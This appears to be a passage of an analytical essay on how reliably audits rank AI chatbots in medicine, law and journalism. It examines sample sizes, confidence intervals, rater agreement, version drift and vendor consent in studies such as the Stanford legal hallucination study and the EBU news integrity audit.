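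The test supports the claim that ChatGPT-5.5 did better than Grok 4.1 on such questions, and similar raters would probably agree. It gives much weaker support for the full ranking. Gemini, in the middle, was 10 answers behind ChatGPT and 11 ahead of Grok, and the totals alone don't show whether either gap is due to chance.

Twenty questions can be enough to identify the best product when it wins nearly all of them. In *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, three evaluators scored answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. ChatGPT's answers contained less misinformation than each rival's on all 20 questions. Gemini did better than Copilot on eight and worse on 12, so their order remained uncertain. The main analysis compared the products question by question, which avoided treating three ratings of one answer as three independent results. The 20 to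 0 split rules out luck in the choice of questions, but all three evaluators may have favored ChatGPT's style.

More often, a set of 20 answers gives an imprecise estimate. *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance* examined advice for people with an irregular heartbeat. Of one chatbot's 20 answers about diet, 15 matched the scientific consensus, compared with 11 in the reference group. The odds ratio was 3.05, with an interval from 0.48 to 19.34, so the chatbot's odds of a correct answer could be anywhere from about half to 19 times those of the reference group.

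High scores also make models harder to tell apart. In *Comparative performance evaluation of large language models in answering esophageal cancer-related questions*, five models all averaged above 4 out of 5. An overall test found a significant difference in how easy their answers about surgery were to understand (p = 0.028), with Gemini first and Grok last. But no pair of models differed significantly after a Bonferroni correction, so the audit doesn't show that any one model was easier to understand than another.

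Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, built a much larger test from 300 published cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. Eight models each wrote second opinions in the roles of several specialists, then combined them into one report. Each model did this twice, once in free form and once with a fixed structure for its clinical reasoning. The researchers used physicians' ratings on 110 of the cases to calibrate a language model as a judge, which then scored the 3,040 reports on the other 190 cases.

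GPT-5.6-Sol led on every component. With 190 cases, the ranking is less sensitive to which cases happened to be chosen than in the five-chatbot audit, but the judge may still favour some models' reports, especially if the physicians didn't rate reports from all eight models. Some models may also have seen the cases in training, since they come from a well-known published series.

The evidence that structured reasoning helps is weaker than one would expect from the number of reports. Structured reports scored higher on average than free-form ones for seven of the eight models. If structure made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 7% of the time. The advantage was clearest for advice on managing the patient's condition, where structured reports averaged 2.74 and free-form ones 2.44.

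Human experts can also judge large sets of answers. Bokov and colleagues describe Medieval, a blinded 2026 evaluation in which experts from several disciplines judged answers to 685 real and simulated clinical questions and recorded fabricated medical facts separately. For a chatbot that passes half its questions, the standard error of its pass rate is about 7 percentage points with 50 questions and about 2 with 685.

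### Consensus answers and human baselines

Many audits score an answer by whether it matches what most clinicians would say. This works badly where clinicians are divided. *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning* compared ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 with clinicians' most popular answers to 97 questions, and classed 46 of the questions as controversial. The published percentages for each subspecialty imply these totals:

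| Model | Matches on 51 non-controversial questions | Matches on 46 controversial questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 38 (75%) | 19 (41%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 (80%) | 26 (57%) |
| Grok-3 | 39 (76%) | 25 (54%) |

Gemini's lead over ChatGPT was three answers on the non-controversial questions and seven on the controversial ones. Most of the gap in the combined score therefore comes from questions on which a model could disagree with the most popular answer and still agree with many surgeons. The subspecialty results are even less stable. Grok's 75% on controversial joint reconstruction questions is three answers out of four, and the study sensibly ran no significance tests on groups that small.

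Auditors can account for disagreement among clinicians by scoring each answer by the share who chose it. If 55% of surgeons would operate and 45% would wait, a model that advises waiting would get 0.45 instead of zero. Bokov and colleagues cite work that compares diagnoses with several expert opinions instead of a single majority label. They also note that when a second doctor disagrees with the first, it isn't always possible to tell which was right.

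An error rate is also hard to judge without knowing how clinicians would have done on the same questions. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, raters marked 17.3% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots' answers. About 10% of the experts' answers and 3% of the chatbots' were potentially harmful or misleading. Raters may have marked the experts down for short answers, as may have happened in Bologna and colleagues' study. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the five-chatbot audit's 49.6% rate of problematic answers, because nobody knows how many such answers busy doctors would have given to the same 50 questions.

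### Harm grades, version records and slow publication

Medical auditors are good at distinguishing errors from dangerous advice. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, an audit of 11 questions about a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in eight of 44 answers, but no potentially harmful advice. The respiratory study likewise scored accuracy and safety separately. Separate scores are more useful to patients than one average, because a wrong discovery date and a wrong dose can lower a combined score equally.

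Reporting has also improved. Medicine now has a reporting guideline for chatbot audits, CHART, whose items include model identifiers and how the team wrote its prompts. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, an audit of advice on nerve pain in diabetes, recorded each chatbot's displayed version, access route, language and date. It limited its conclusions to the products available during the query period, since such data can't support broader ones.

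Answers collected under one version name may still come from more than one model. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* explains that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed requests related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An auditor who put 40 health questions to Fable 5 that month might have graded answers from both models. If the interface shows which model wrote each answer, the auditor could record it and report the two models' results separately.

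Slow publication undermines much of this care. The five-chatbot audit took 14 months to go from questions to publication. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers* took even longer. Its researchers planned it in October 2024 with three chatbots, added DeepSeek and Grok-3 in early 2025 because of the interest in them, and published in April 2026. They followed CHART, but Copilot didn't display which model it was using, so nobody can now tell which model produced one of their five results.

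### Establishing a dangerous failure without a ranking

A researcher can defend a small audit by saying that it was never meant to rank chatbots. A dangerous answer puts a patient at risk regardless of how many questions the researchers asked or whether another chatbot would have done better. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine, describes a study of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama in which chatbots recommended water for infants and left out emergency precautions about miscarriage.

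Some audit findings are useful even without a reliable ranking of the chatbots. In Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions for which private clinics promote stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers. A health regulator can act on that without knowing which chatbot did it most often. Similarly, Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots for ten scientific references on 25 occasions, and none of the 125 lists was fully accurate.

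*Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* tested five chatbots on 20 questions about hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. Ten of the 100 answers were unsafe: one from ChatGPT, three from Doubao and two from each of the others. The differences were far from significant (p = 0.797), and the confidence intervals for the unsafe-answer rate run from 1% to 24% for ChatGPT and from 5% to 36% for Doubao, so the audit can't establish a ranking. The published Q statistic implies that all ten unsafe answers came from only four or five of the questions. The team could therefore tell doctors which questions to warn parents about, which is more useful than ranking the chatbots.

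Disagreement between raters threatens a claim that a dangerous answer exists, though sampling error doesn't. Two specialists may differ on whether an answer is unsafe or only incomplete, and if the finding consists of a few answers, one mistaken judgement matters a great deal. Such an audit should therefore use its expert time differently from one that compares averages. Once the team has found the worst answers, it can ask five or ten specialists to grade each one independently, and publish the full text so that others can check.

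The number of questions still determines how likely the team is to find a failure. If a chatbot gives an unsafe answer to 2% of questions, an audit has a 64% chance of finding at least one with 50 questions and a 95% chance with 150. For the same reason, finding no errors in a small audit is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. ChatGPT 5.5 made no errors on the 11 questions about wrist injuries, but the Wilson interval for its error rate extends to 26%. Gemini and Copilot each gave four inaccurate answers, and even if each had been compared with ChatGPT alone, a 4 to 0 split gives an exact p-value of 0.125. The audit showed that Gemini and Copilot could mislead a patient about this injury, but it did not show that ChatGPT was safer.

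## Legal audits and whether their rankings hold

A lawyer who doubts an AI product's answer can open the case it cites and read what the court decided, which is a more direct check than most medical questions allow. But courts disagree with one another, later decisions overrule earlier ones, and a real case may not support the claim it is cited for. The leading legal research products also search private databases, and the products' owners control who can test them.

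### What the Stanford study counted as a hallucination

In late 2023 and early 2024 the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters launched research assistants that search the publisher's documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. The companies claimed that this method, retrieval-augmented generation, largely prevented hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) tested those claims by putting 202 queries to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4.

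The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 with a false premise. The Stanford and Yale researchers registered the queries before running them, so they couldn't keep only the ones the products failed. They chose hard queries and say their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily use, but they didn't need a representative sample to test a claim of "hallucination-free" citations.

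They judged whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether it was grounded. An answer was correct if it was accurate and relevant, and incorrect if it contained any false information. A correct answer was grounded if its main statements cited legal documents that supported them. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided the point. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

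An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete, and only answers that were both correct and grounded counted as accurate.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Wilson interval for hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 27% to 40% |
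| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% | 13% to 24% |

### Which parts of the order hold

The hallucination rates of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool differed by 16 percentage points. With 202 queries each, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 8 to 24. In a paired test, the p-value would be about 0.001 even if the two products never hallucinated on the same query. Similar queries may have failed together, which would widen the interval, but the variance would have to be about 3.7 times as large before the interval included zero.

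The hallucination rates of Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI differ by about one point, which is too little to rank them when the margin of error is more than seven points. Lexis+ AI was far more accurate, because Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most queries. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and about 45% for both Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but nearly twice as many hallucinations, so the ranking of the two Thomson Reuters products depends on the measure.

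One of three lawyers coded each answer by hand, and a fourth, who had only the written instructions, coded a random sample of 48. The fourth lawyer agreed with the first label on 41 of the 48 (85.4%, with an interval from 73% to 93%), and kappa was 0.77. The sample included only about a dozen answers per product, too few to tell whether one product's answers were harder to judge.

Random disagreement of this size wouldn't reverse the ranking of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool. If another labeller disputed 15% of the labels, about 60 would change across the two tools. Westlaw's tool had 33 more hallucinations, so even if every change affected whether an answer counted as a hallucination, more than three quarters of the changes would have to favour Westlaw's tool to reverse the ranking.

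A different definition of hallucination could weaken the ranking more. Magesh and colleagues found that reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant case, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. These errors affected about 20% of all Westlaw queries and 5% of all Lexis+ AI queries, which accounts for nearly the whole gap between the products. Errors from poor retrieval or from citing inapplicable law were about equally common in both. Someone who counted only invented cases as hallucinations might therefore find no difference.

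Counting an answer as hallucinated if it contains one false statement also penalises long answers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been 350 words long, with the same number of errors per word as before, its hallucination rate would have been about 26%, so length might explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools. The extra errors would still be real, and a lawyer would have to check them.

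GPT-4 hallucinated more than the legal products, but this comparison is less reliable than the number of queries suggests, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and gave it no documents to search. A more cautious prompt might have produced fewer false statements and more refusals.

### The dispute over the wrong product

The first version of the study, in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's tool. It compared Lexis+ AI, which searches case law and statutes, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only how-to guides, templates and articles. The legal technology site LawSites reported criticism that the two products were too different to compare fairly. The study also quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he was talking about the Westlaw tool.

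One of the study's examples was a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She did not dissent, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise. When Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, put the same question to Westlaw's tool, it corrected the mistake. His test raised a fair objection to the study's choice of product, but one answer is little evidence of a tool's hallucination rate, and the question wasn't among the 202 that the researchers scored.

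Thomson Reuters said primary legal research was not the intended use of Ask Practical Law AI. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the first version of the study appeared, and the team ran all the queries on the tool between 23 and 27 May.

The critics were right that the comparison was unfair, and the new results supported them on accuracy. Westlaw's tool was much more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated more often. When the team added Westlaw's tool, they rechecked every hallucination label and got nearly identical results for the other products, so a change in the labellers' standards is unlikely to explain the difference.

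LexisNexis objected too, although its product had ranked first. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate, and that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what counts as one. The company had promised only that each linked citation would lead to a real document. Magesh and colleagues argue that by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would be free of hallucinations.

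The test dates are a more serious problem for the ranking. The team tested Lexis+ AI between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version in late April. The team therefore compared Westlaw results from late May with results from a version of Lexis+ AI that customers could no longer use. The data support the ranking of the two products as tested, but they do not show which was better on any day when a law firm could have chosen between them.

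### Results that outlived the products

The journal version appeared in April 2025, a year after the first queries. In February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*, the company renamed the product and said it had grown into a wider system for drafting, research and analysis. Commentators still cite the 2024 rates. In April 2026, LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* repeated the 17% and 33% figures, with a clear warning that they came from older products. But a blog it quotes took the study as proof that no legal AI product now on the market had solved the problem, which tests of three products from 2024 can't establish.

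Newer evidence supports the study's broad definition. LLRX discusses *United States v. Farris* (2026), in which a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a later Thomson Reuters product. The cases cited in the brief were real, so a count of invented cases would have missed these errors.

### The Vals Legal AI Reports

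Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published two comparisons in 2025. The first, in February, covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents and extracting data. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists four products in the results: CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Vecflow's Oliver. Vals scored their responses automatically against reference answers. It also evaluated Lexis+ AI, but the product was later withdrawn from the sections in the report.

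The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covered legal research and used human raters. Law firms contributed 200 questions with reference answers, and Vals later dropped one because of an error. Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at one American firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Vals averaged their scores, weighting accuracy at 50%, the authority of the sources at 40% and presentation at 10%.

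Counsel Stack ranked first, but all four products scored between 74% and 78% overall. The report gives no confidence intervals and no measure of agreement between raters. If the difference between two products' scores on a question had a standard deviation of 25 points, the confidence interval for their average difference would extend 3.5 points either way. The four-point gap between first and last would barely be statistically significant in a single test, and would not be significant after correcting for all six pairwise comparisons. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 4,900 questions. A standard deviation of 25 points isn't pessimistic, since the AI products' scores on one published example ranged from 3% to 80%.

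ChatGPT's rank also depends on the weights. It came last of the four overall because its sources scored six points below the specialist average. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports accuracy scores of 81% for Counsel Stack, 80% for Alexi and ChatGPT, and 79% for Midpage. A firm that checks every source itself would have no reason to rank ChatGPT last.

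The lawyers scored 69%, five to nine points below the AI products, and a gap of that size probably survives sampling error. It is less clear what the gap means, because the lawyers came from one firm and Vals suggests that their short answers left out elements of the reference answers. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent, unless Vals calculated the margins differently. Vals says that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers won the rest by nine. Those figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points for the AI products, rather than five to nine.

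Some of the other findings rest on few questions. Scores were 14 points lower on questions about several jurisdictions, but there were only 14 such questions, and Vals's remarks on surveys of all 50 states rest on a single question. A third rater checked only scores of zero, so the check could correct marks that were too harsh but not marks that were too generous. In one case ChatGPT declined to answer, but the raters still gave it half a point on average, "for unknown reasons" according to the report.

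### Law firms, librarians and newer benchmarks

The law firm Linklaters tests general models, so it needs no permission from legal publishers. Its *The LinksAI English Law Benchmark* has 50 hard questions from ten practice areas. Senior lawyers from each area mark the answers out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. In February 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0. The firm's summary includes no confidence interval or measure of agreement between markers. If the difference between the two models' marks on each question had a standard deviation of two marks, the confidence interval around o1's 0.4-mark lead would extend nearly 0.6 marks either way. Detecting a lead of that size reliably would then take about 200 questions.

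The improvement over time is much clearer. The best model in October 2023 scored 4.4, and a gain of two marks on 50 questions is too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Changes in method could still explain some of the gain. The Law Gazette reports that after the first round Linklaters said it would offer more sophisticated prompts, and lawyers marking 16 months later may have applied a different standard.

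The Australian firm Allens (2025) runs a sister benchmark, in which 23 of its lawyers assessed seven models on 30 questions. The top two were o1 and GPT-4o. With the same assumed spread of two marks out of ten, 30 questions can detect a difference of about one mark between two models. There are 21 pairs of models to compare. Allens also found that GPT-4o did worse overall with web search off, although search results seemed to weaken some answers.

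Law librarians have compared the commercial products directly, but on a very small scale. LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) describes how three librarians tried Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI on three research scenarios. They wisely described each product's strengths instead of naming a winner, since even winning all three scenarios would give an exact p-value of only 0.25. UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compares the LexisNexis and Westlaw tools for 50-state surveys, starting from a single prompt about emotional distress claims. Librarians can use such a demonstration to learn how each tool handles a vague request, but not to determine which is more accurate.

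The Singapore Academy of Law, a professional body, had an outside company, Resaro, test its own research assistant, LawNet AI. *Grounding Legal Research* describes Resaro's tests for incorrect and incomplete answers. Resaro tested only one product, so there was no ranking that could have been due to chance.

Vals has since published larger and more frequent comparisons, but they test models, not the research products that lawyers buy. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon are within 0.26 points of one another at the top of Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026). Detecting a gap of that size would take about 58,000 questions if two models disagreed on 5% of them. Few lawyers would notice the difference. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), published in November, reported on a newer Vals evaluation of 23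 models as guides for people with civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, a weakness that matters regardless of how the models rank.

Vals also runs a benchmark that Harvey, a legal AI company, wrote. The October 2026 results (Vals AI, 2026) improve on the 2025 report by including error bars, but the bars show one standard error instead of a 95% interval. When two models' bars just touch, the difference between their scores has a p-value of about 0.16. Near the bottom of the table, scores rise in steps of about 0.42 points, which is consistent with each step being one more success in 240 attempts.

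The scoring rule can change scores even more in law than in medicine. Harvey (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on another of its benchmarks and 2.5% on this one, which counts a task only if the work meets every criterion. The tasks differ, but the rule alone could produce a gap that large. A model that met each of 49 independent criteria 92.7% of the time would meet all of them about 2.5% of the time.

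### Should vendors have to consent?

Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt into its legal research report, and vLex agreed to take part but later withdrew, saying the study was not designed for enterprise tools. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. The ranking therefore can't help a firm choose between Westlaw and Lexis, even if it orders the remaining products perfectly.

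Auditors have good reasons to work with vendors. If Thomson Reuters had cooperated with the Stanford team from the start, the first version of the study would have tested the right product. Vals checked each connection with the vendor before collecting answers, and kept the questions secret so that nobody could prepare for them. Consent also solves a legal problem, because the LexisNexis terms of service prohibit automated access. Participants at a 2024 workshop of British firms and suppliers agreed that vendors should share responsibility for benchmarks with law firms, clients, academics and regulators, and that everyone needed consistent definitions of accuracy and hallucination (Litig, 2024).

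The right to withdraw is much harder to defend. Suppose six products have true scores that vary with a standard deviation of ten points, and the three weakest drop out. The remaining three will average about seven points more than all six, so readers will think the market is better than it is. vLex may have had a sound objection to the method, but readers cannot distinguish its withdrawal from an attempt to hide a poor score.

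Vendors also gain from a good result. Alexi (2025) announced that the "independent" report had confirmed its strong performance, and pointed out that many well-known companies had stayed away. Vals discloses that at least one participant is also its customer. Outside raters marked anonymised answers, so this doesn't mean the scores were biased, but it is a reason to publish the individual marks. Magesh and colleagues warn that audits led by vendors of facial recognition and hiring software missed serious problems, and would prefer professional bodies or other third parties to run legal benchmarks.

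An auditor can ask a company to confirm the right product and settings, and print its objections beside the results, without letting it remove the scores. Some companies would then decline to help, and the auditor would have to get access through a customer and enter the questions by hand. The Stanford team entered its queries by hand, which at about 200 per product is little work compared with checking the answers. But Thomson Reuters refused the team access to Westlaw's tool, and the team had no results for it until the company changed its mind.

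## Journalism audits and whether their rankings hold

Journalists who audit AI assistants often check answers against their own newsroom's articles, so they can spot an altered quotation that another rater would miss. They also work for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers. Both facts matter for the largest audit of this kind, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC.

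### How 22 broadcasters tested four assistants

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Finland's Yle did this in two languages, which made 23 sets of answers. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers ignored difficulty when choosing them. A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

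The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks while collecting answers.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants, and without it the figure would be 34%. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with a significant issue, using the counts for the separate criteria in the report's appendix.

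| Criterion | Perplexity | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 30% | 36% | 37% | 76% |
| Factual accuracy | 16.3% | 19.9% | 18.4% | 13.9% |
| Sourcing | 14.8% | 23.6% | 15.4% | 71.6% |
| Direct quotes, where used | 10.6% | 10.7% | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Opinions added to the broadcaster's content, where used | 6.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 11.3% |
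| Context | 9.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 12.6% |

### Why Gemini came last overall and first on accuracy

On factual accuracy alone, Gemini moves from last place to first. Journalists found significant inaccuracies in 94 of its 675 answers, compared with 111 of 681 for Perplexity, 124 of 675 for Copilot and 135 of 678 for ChatGPT.

Gemini's last place overall comes almost entirely from sourcing. The overall figure counts an answer as a failure if it has a significant issue on any criterion, and an answer without a direct link to a source automatically has one. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. Across the criteria other than sourcing, Gemini had 343 significant issues, Copilot 348, ChatGPT 299 and Perplexity 295.

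The wording of the prompts may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse than it would in normal use. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that didn't include CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to the request for the broadcaster's sources by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. All four assistants received the same request, so the fault is real, but few people begin a question that way. The broadcasters could have measured the effect of the request by repeating some questions without it.

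Gemini's first place on accuracy also depends on how accuracy is measured. The EBU's main text combines factual accuracy with the accuracy of quotations, and on that measure all four assistants had significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini's advantage disappears because it misquoted people more often than the others did.

The ranking also depends on where journalists drew the line between "some" and "significant" issues. If we count both, Copilot had the lowest share of inaccurate answers (45.3%), followed by Perplexity (45.7%), Gemini (50.1%) and ChatGPT (51.5%).

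Missing links may have hidden some of Gemini's errors too. About 280 of its answers gave journalists no direct source to check. If they overlooked a significant error in 41 of those, or about one in seven, Gemini's lead over ChatGPT would disappear. Some journalists reported that fact-checking a single answer could take several hours.

### What 30 shared questions can support

The audit collected 2,709 answers, but every broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, so each assistant answered each question 22 or 23 times, mostly in translation. An assistant that gets a story wrong in German may well get it wrong in Dutch too, so the audit's advantage over the invented one is probably smaller than the number of answers suggests.

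With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 2.1, so 675 answers carry as much information as about 325 independent ones. The EBU published the share of answers with a significant issue, leaving out sourcing, for 12 of the 30 questions. It ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" These rates suggest a correlation between about 0.04 and 0.06, so 0.05 is realistic. That estimate pools all four assistants, and the correlation within one assistant's answers could be higher.

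The next table uses a design effect of 2.1 for the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue: Gemini above Copilot | 39 | 32 to 46 |
| Context: Copilot above Gemini | 10.7 | 5 to 17 |
| Any significant issue: Copilot above Perplexity | 7 | 0 to 14 |
| Accuracy: ChatGPT above Gemini | 6.0 | 0 to 12 |
| Accuracy: Perplexity above Gemini | 2.4 | −3 to 8 |

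Gemini's last place overall is secure for these products and prompts. Even if each of the 30 questions counted as a single observation, the interval for its gap with Copilot would run from about 16 to 62 points. Gemini also had the worst sourcing when the BBC tested the same four products with different questions in December 2024. Copilot's last place on context is also secure. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed it to Copilot's short answers, which left little room to explain complex stories.

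The order of the other three is much less certain, and so is the whole accuracy ranking. If we treated the answers as independent, Gemini's lead over ChatGPT on accuracy would have a p-value of 0.003, low enough to remain significant after correcting for six comparisons. With the design effect, the p-value rises to 0.04, which is not significant after that correction. A paired analysis might restore significance, but it needs the individual ratings, and the appendix gives only totals. The data rule out a large accuracy problem specific to Gemini. Its true rate of significant inaccuracies could be about three points higher than Perplexity's, but probably not ten.

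The claim that problems occur everywhere is well supported, since even the broadcaster that found the fewest recorded a significant issue in 26% of its roughly 120 answers. But when the EBU (2025) announced the results, it said the problems were not tied to language, market or assistant. That is fair for accuracy, where the four assistants were close, but wrong for sourcing, where Gemini's rate of problems was three times ChatGPT's.

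### Quality checks without a measure of agreement

To make the ratings consistent, the organisers removed the assistants' names from the answers and gave journalists written and video instructions with examples of "some" and "significant" issues. Each broadcaster's project team then checked whether every significant issue had clear evidence and the right label, and a central team checked again.

These checks mostly let the project teams correct ratings that were too harsh, and gave them little chance of finding errors that journalists had missed. The third rater in the Vals legal study, who looked only at scores of zero, had the same limitation. The report also gives no agreement coefficient and doesn't describe a second, independent rating of any answer, so readers can't tell how often another journalist would have called the same issue significant.

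The share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With about 120 answers each, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 18 points, less than half of the 41 observed. Assistants may do worse in some languages or have trouble reading some broadcasters' websites, and some newsrooms may grade more strictly. The EBU warns that it didn't design the study to compare countries.

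The broadcasters could have separated some of these causes if those that shared a language had rated some of each other's answers. Three used German, three French and four English. The German broadcasters ARD and ZDF, for example, could have compared their standards directly this way.

Differences in strictness have less effect on the ranking of assistants, because every broadcaster tested all four. Having 271 raters also helps, because only a preference shared by many of them could noticeably affect the total.

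### A new ChatGPT before publication

The EBU published the results on 21 October 2025, more than four months after collecting the last answers. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's ranking applied to a version that most of its free users no longer had. The EBU disclosed the replacement in the report's table of versions and noted that several other assistants had also changed, though Gemini's default was still called 2.5 Flash.

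Full Fact repeats its questions every day, but the broadcasters collected each answer only once. The only comparison over time comes from the BBC, whose share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in the December 2024 round to 37% of 237 in 2025. If the answers are treated as independent, the confidence interval for the improvement is about 6 to 22 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

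But the second round also had different questions. The organisers had to choose them further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. On the other hand, the first round used paid versions of three assistants and the second used only free ones, which may have hidden some of the improvement. The BBC figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from easier questions.

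### The 15-country study

In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested eight free chatbots for the Media and Journalism Research Center, a think tank. They chose two politically sensitive topics in each of 15 countries, such as the caste system in India and the National Health Service in the UK. Local experts wrote or checked a reference paragraph on each topic. A separate group of experts then scored the chatbots' descriptions from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone, and averaged the four scores.

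Grok scored highest (4.59), followed by Gemini (4.35), ChatGPT (4.10), Perplexity (4.03), DeepSeek (3.78) and Meta AI (3.63). Gemini's high rank doesn't contradict the broadcasters' results, because none of the four criteria covers sourcing. It is also consistent with Gemini's good result on the broadcasters' accuracy question.

The precision of this ranking depends on how many ratings it contains. Dragomir and colleagues describe hundreds of prompts per topic across all chatbots and languages. But the country averages they quote suggest far fewer ratings. The published text gives 11 different averages for single criteria, and all are multiples of one sixteenth, rounded to two decimals, such as 3.81 (61/16) and 4.69 (75/16).

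Eight chatbots and two topics make 16 combinations for each country. If one expert per country gave each chatbot one whole-number rating per topic on each criterion, every country average would be a multiple of one sixteenth. Averages over many ratings could end in any two decimals, and only about one in six would match a multiple of one sixteenth by chance, so the probability that all 11 would match is far below one in a million. The rounding is also consistent with multiples of one sixteenth, since 4.125 appears as 4.12 and 4.375 as 4.38, and a lot of statistical software rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit.

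The public record doesn't settle whether this inference about the ratings is right. The study has an entry on Zenodo, a research archive. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Verification & Integrity Note* (2026) gives a digital fingerprint of the final PDF, which lets readers check that nobody has changed the file but can't show how many ratings went into an average. According to the note, the full report documents all the data and scoring protocols, but the note mentions no separate file of ratings. If the inference is right, there are 960 ratings (30 topics × eight chatbots × four criteria), and a list of them would confirm it.

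Hundreds of prompts may still have helped the experts form a steadier opinion of each chatbot, but the sample for the ranking would be 30 topics.

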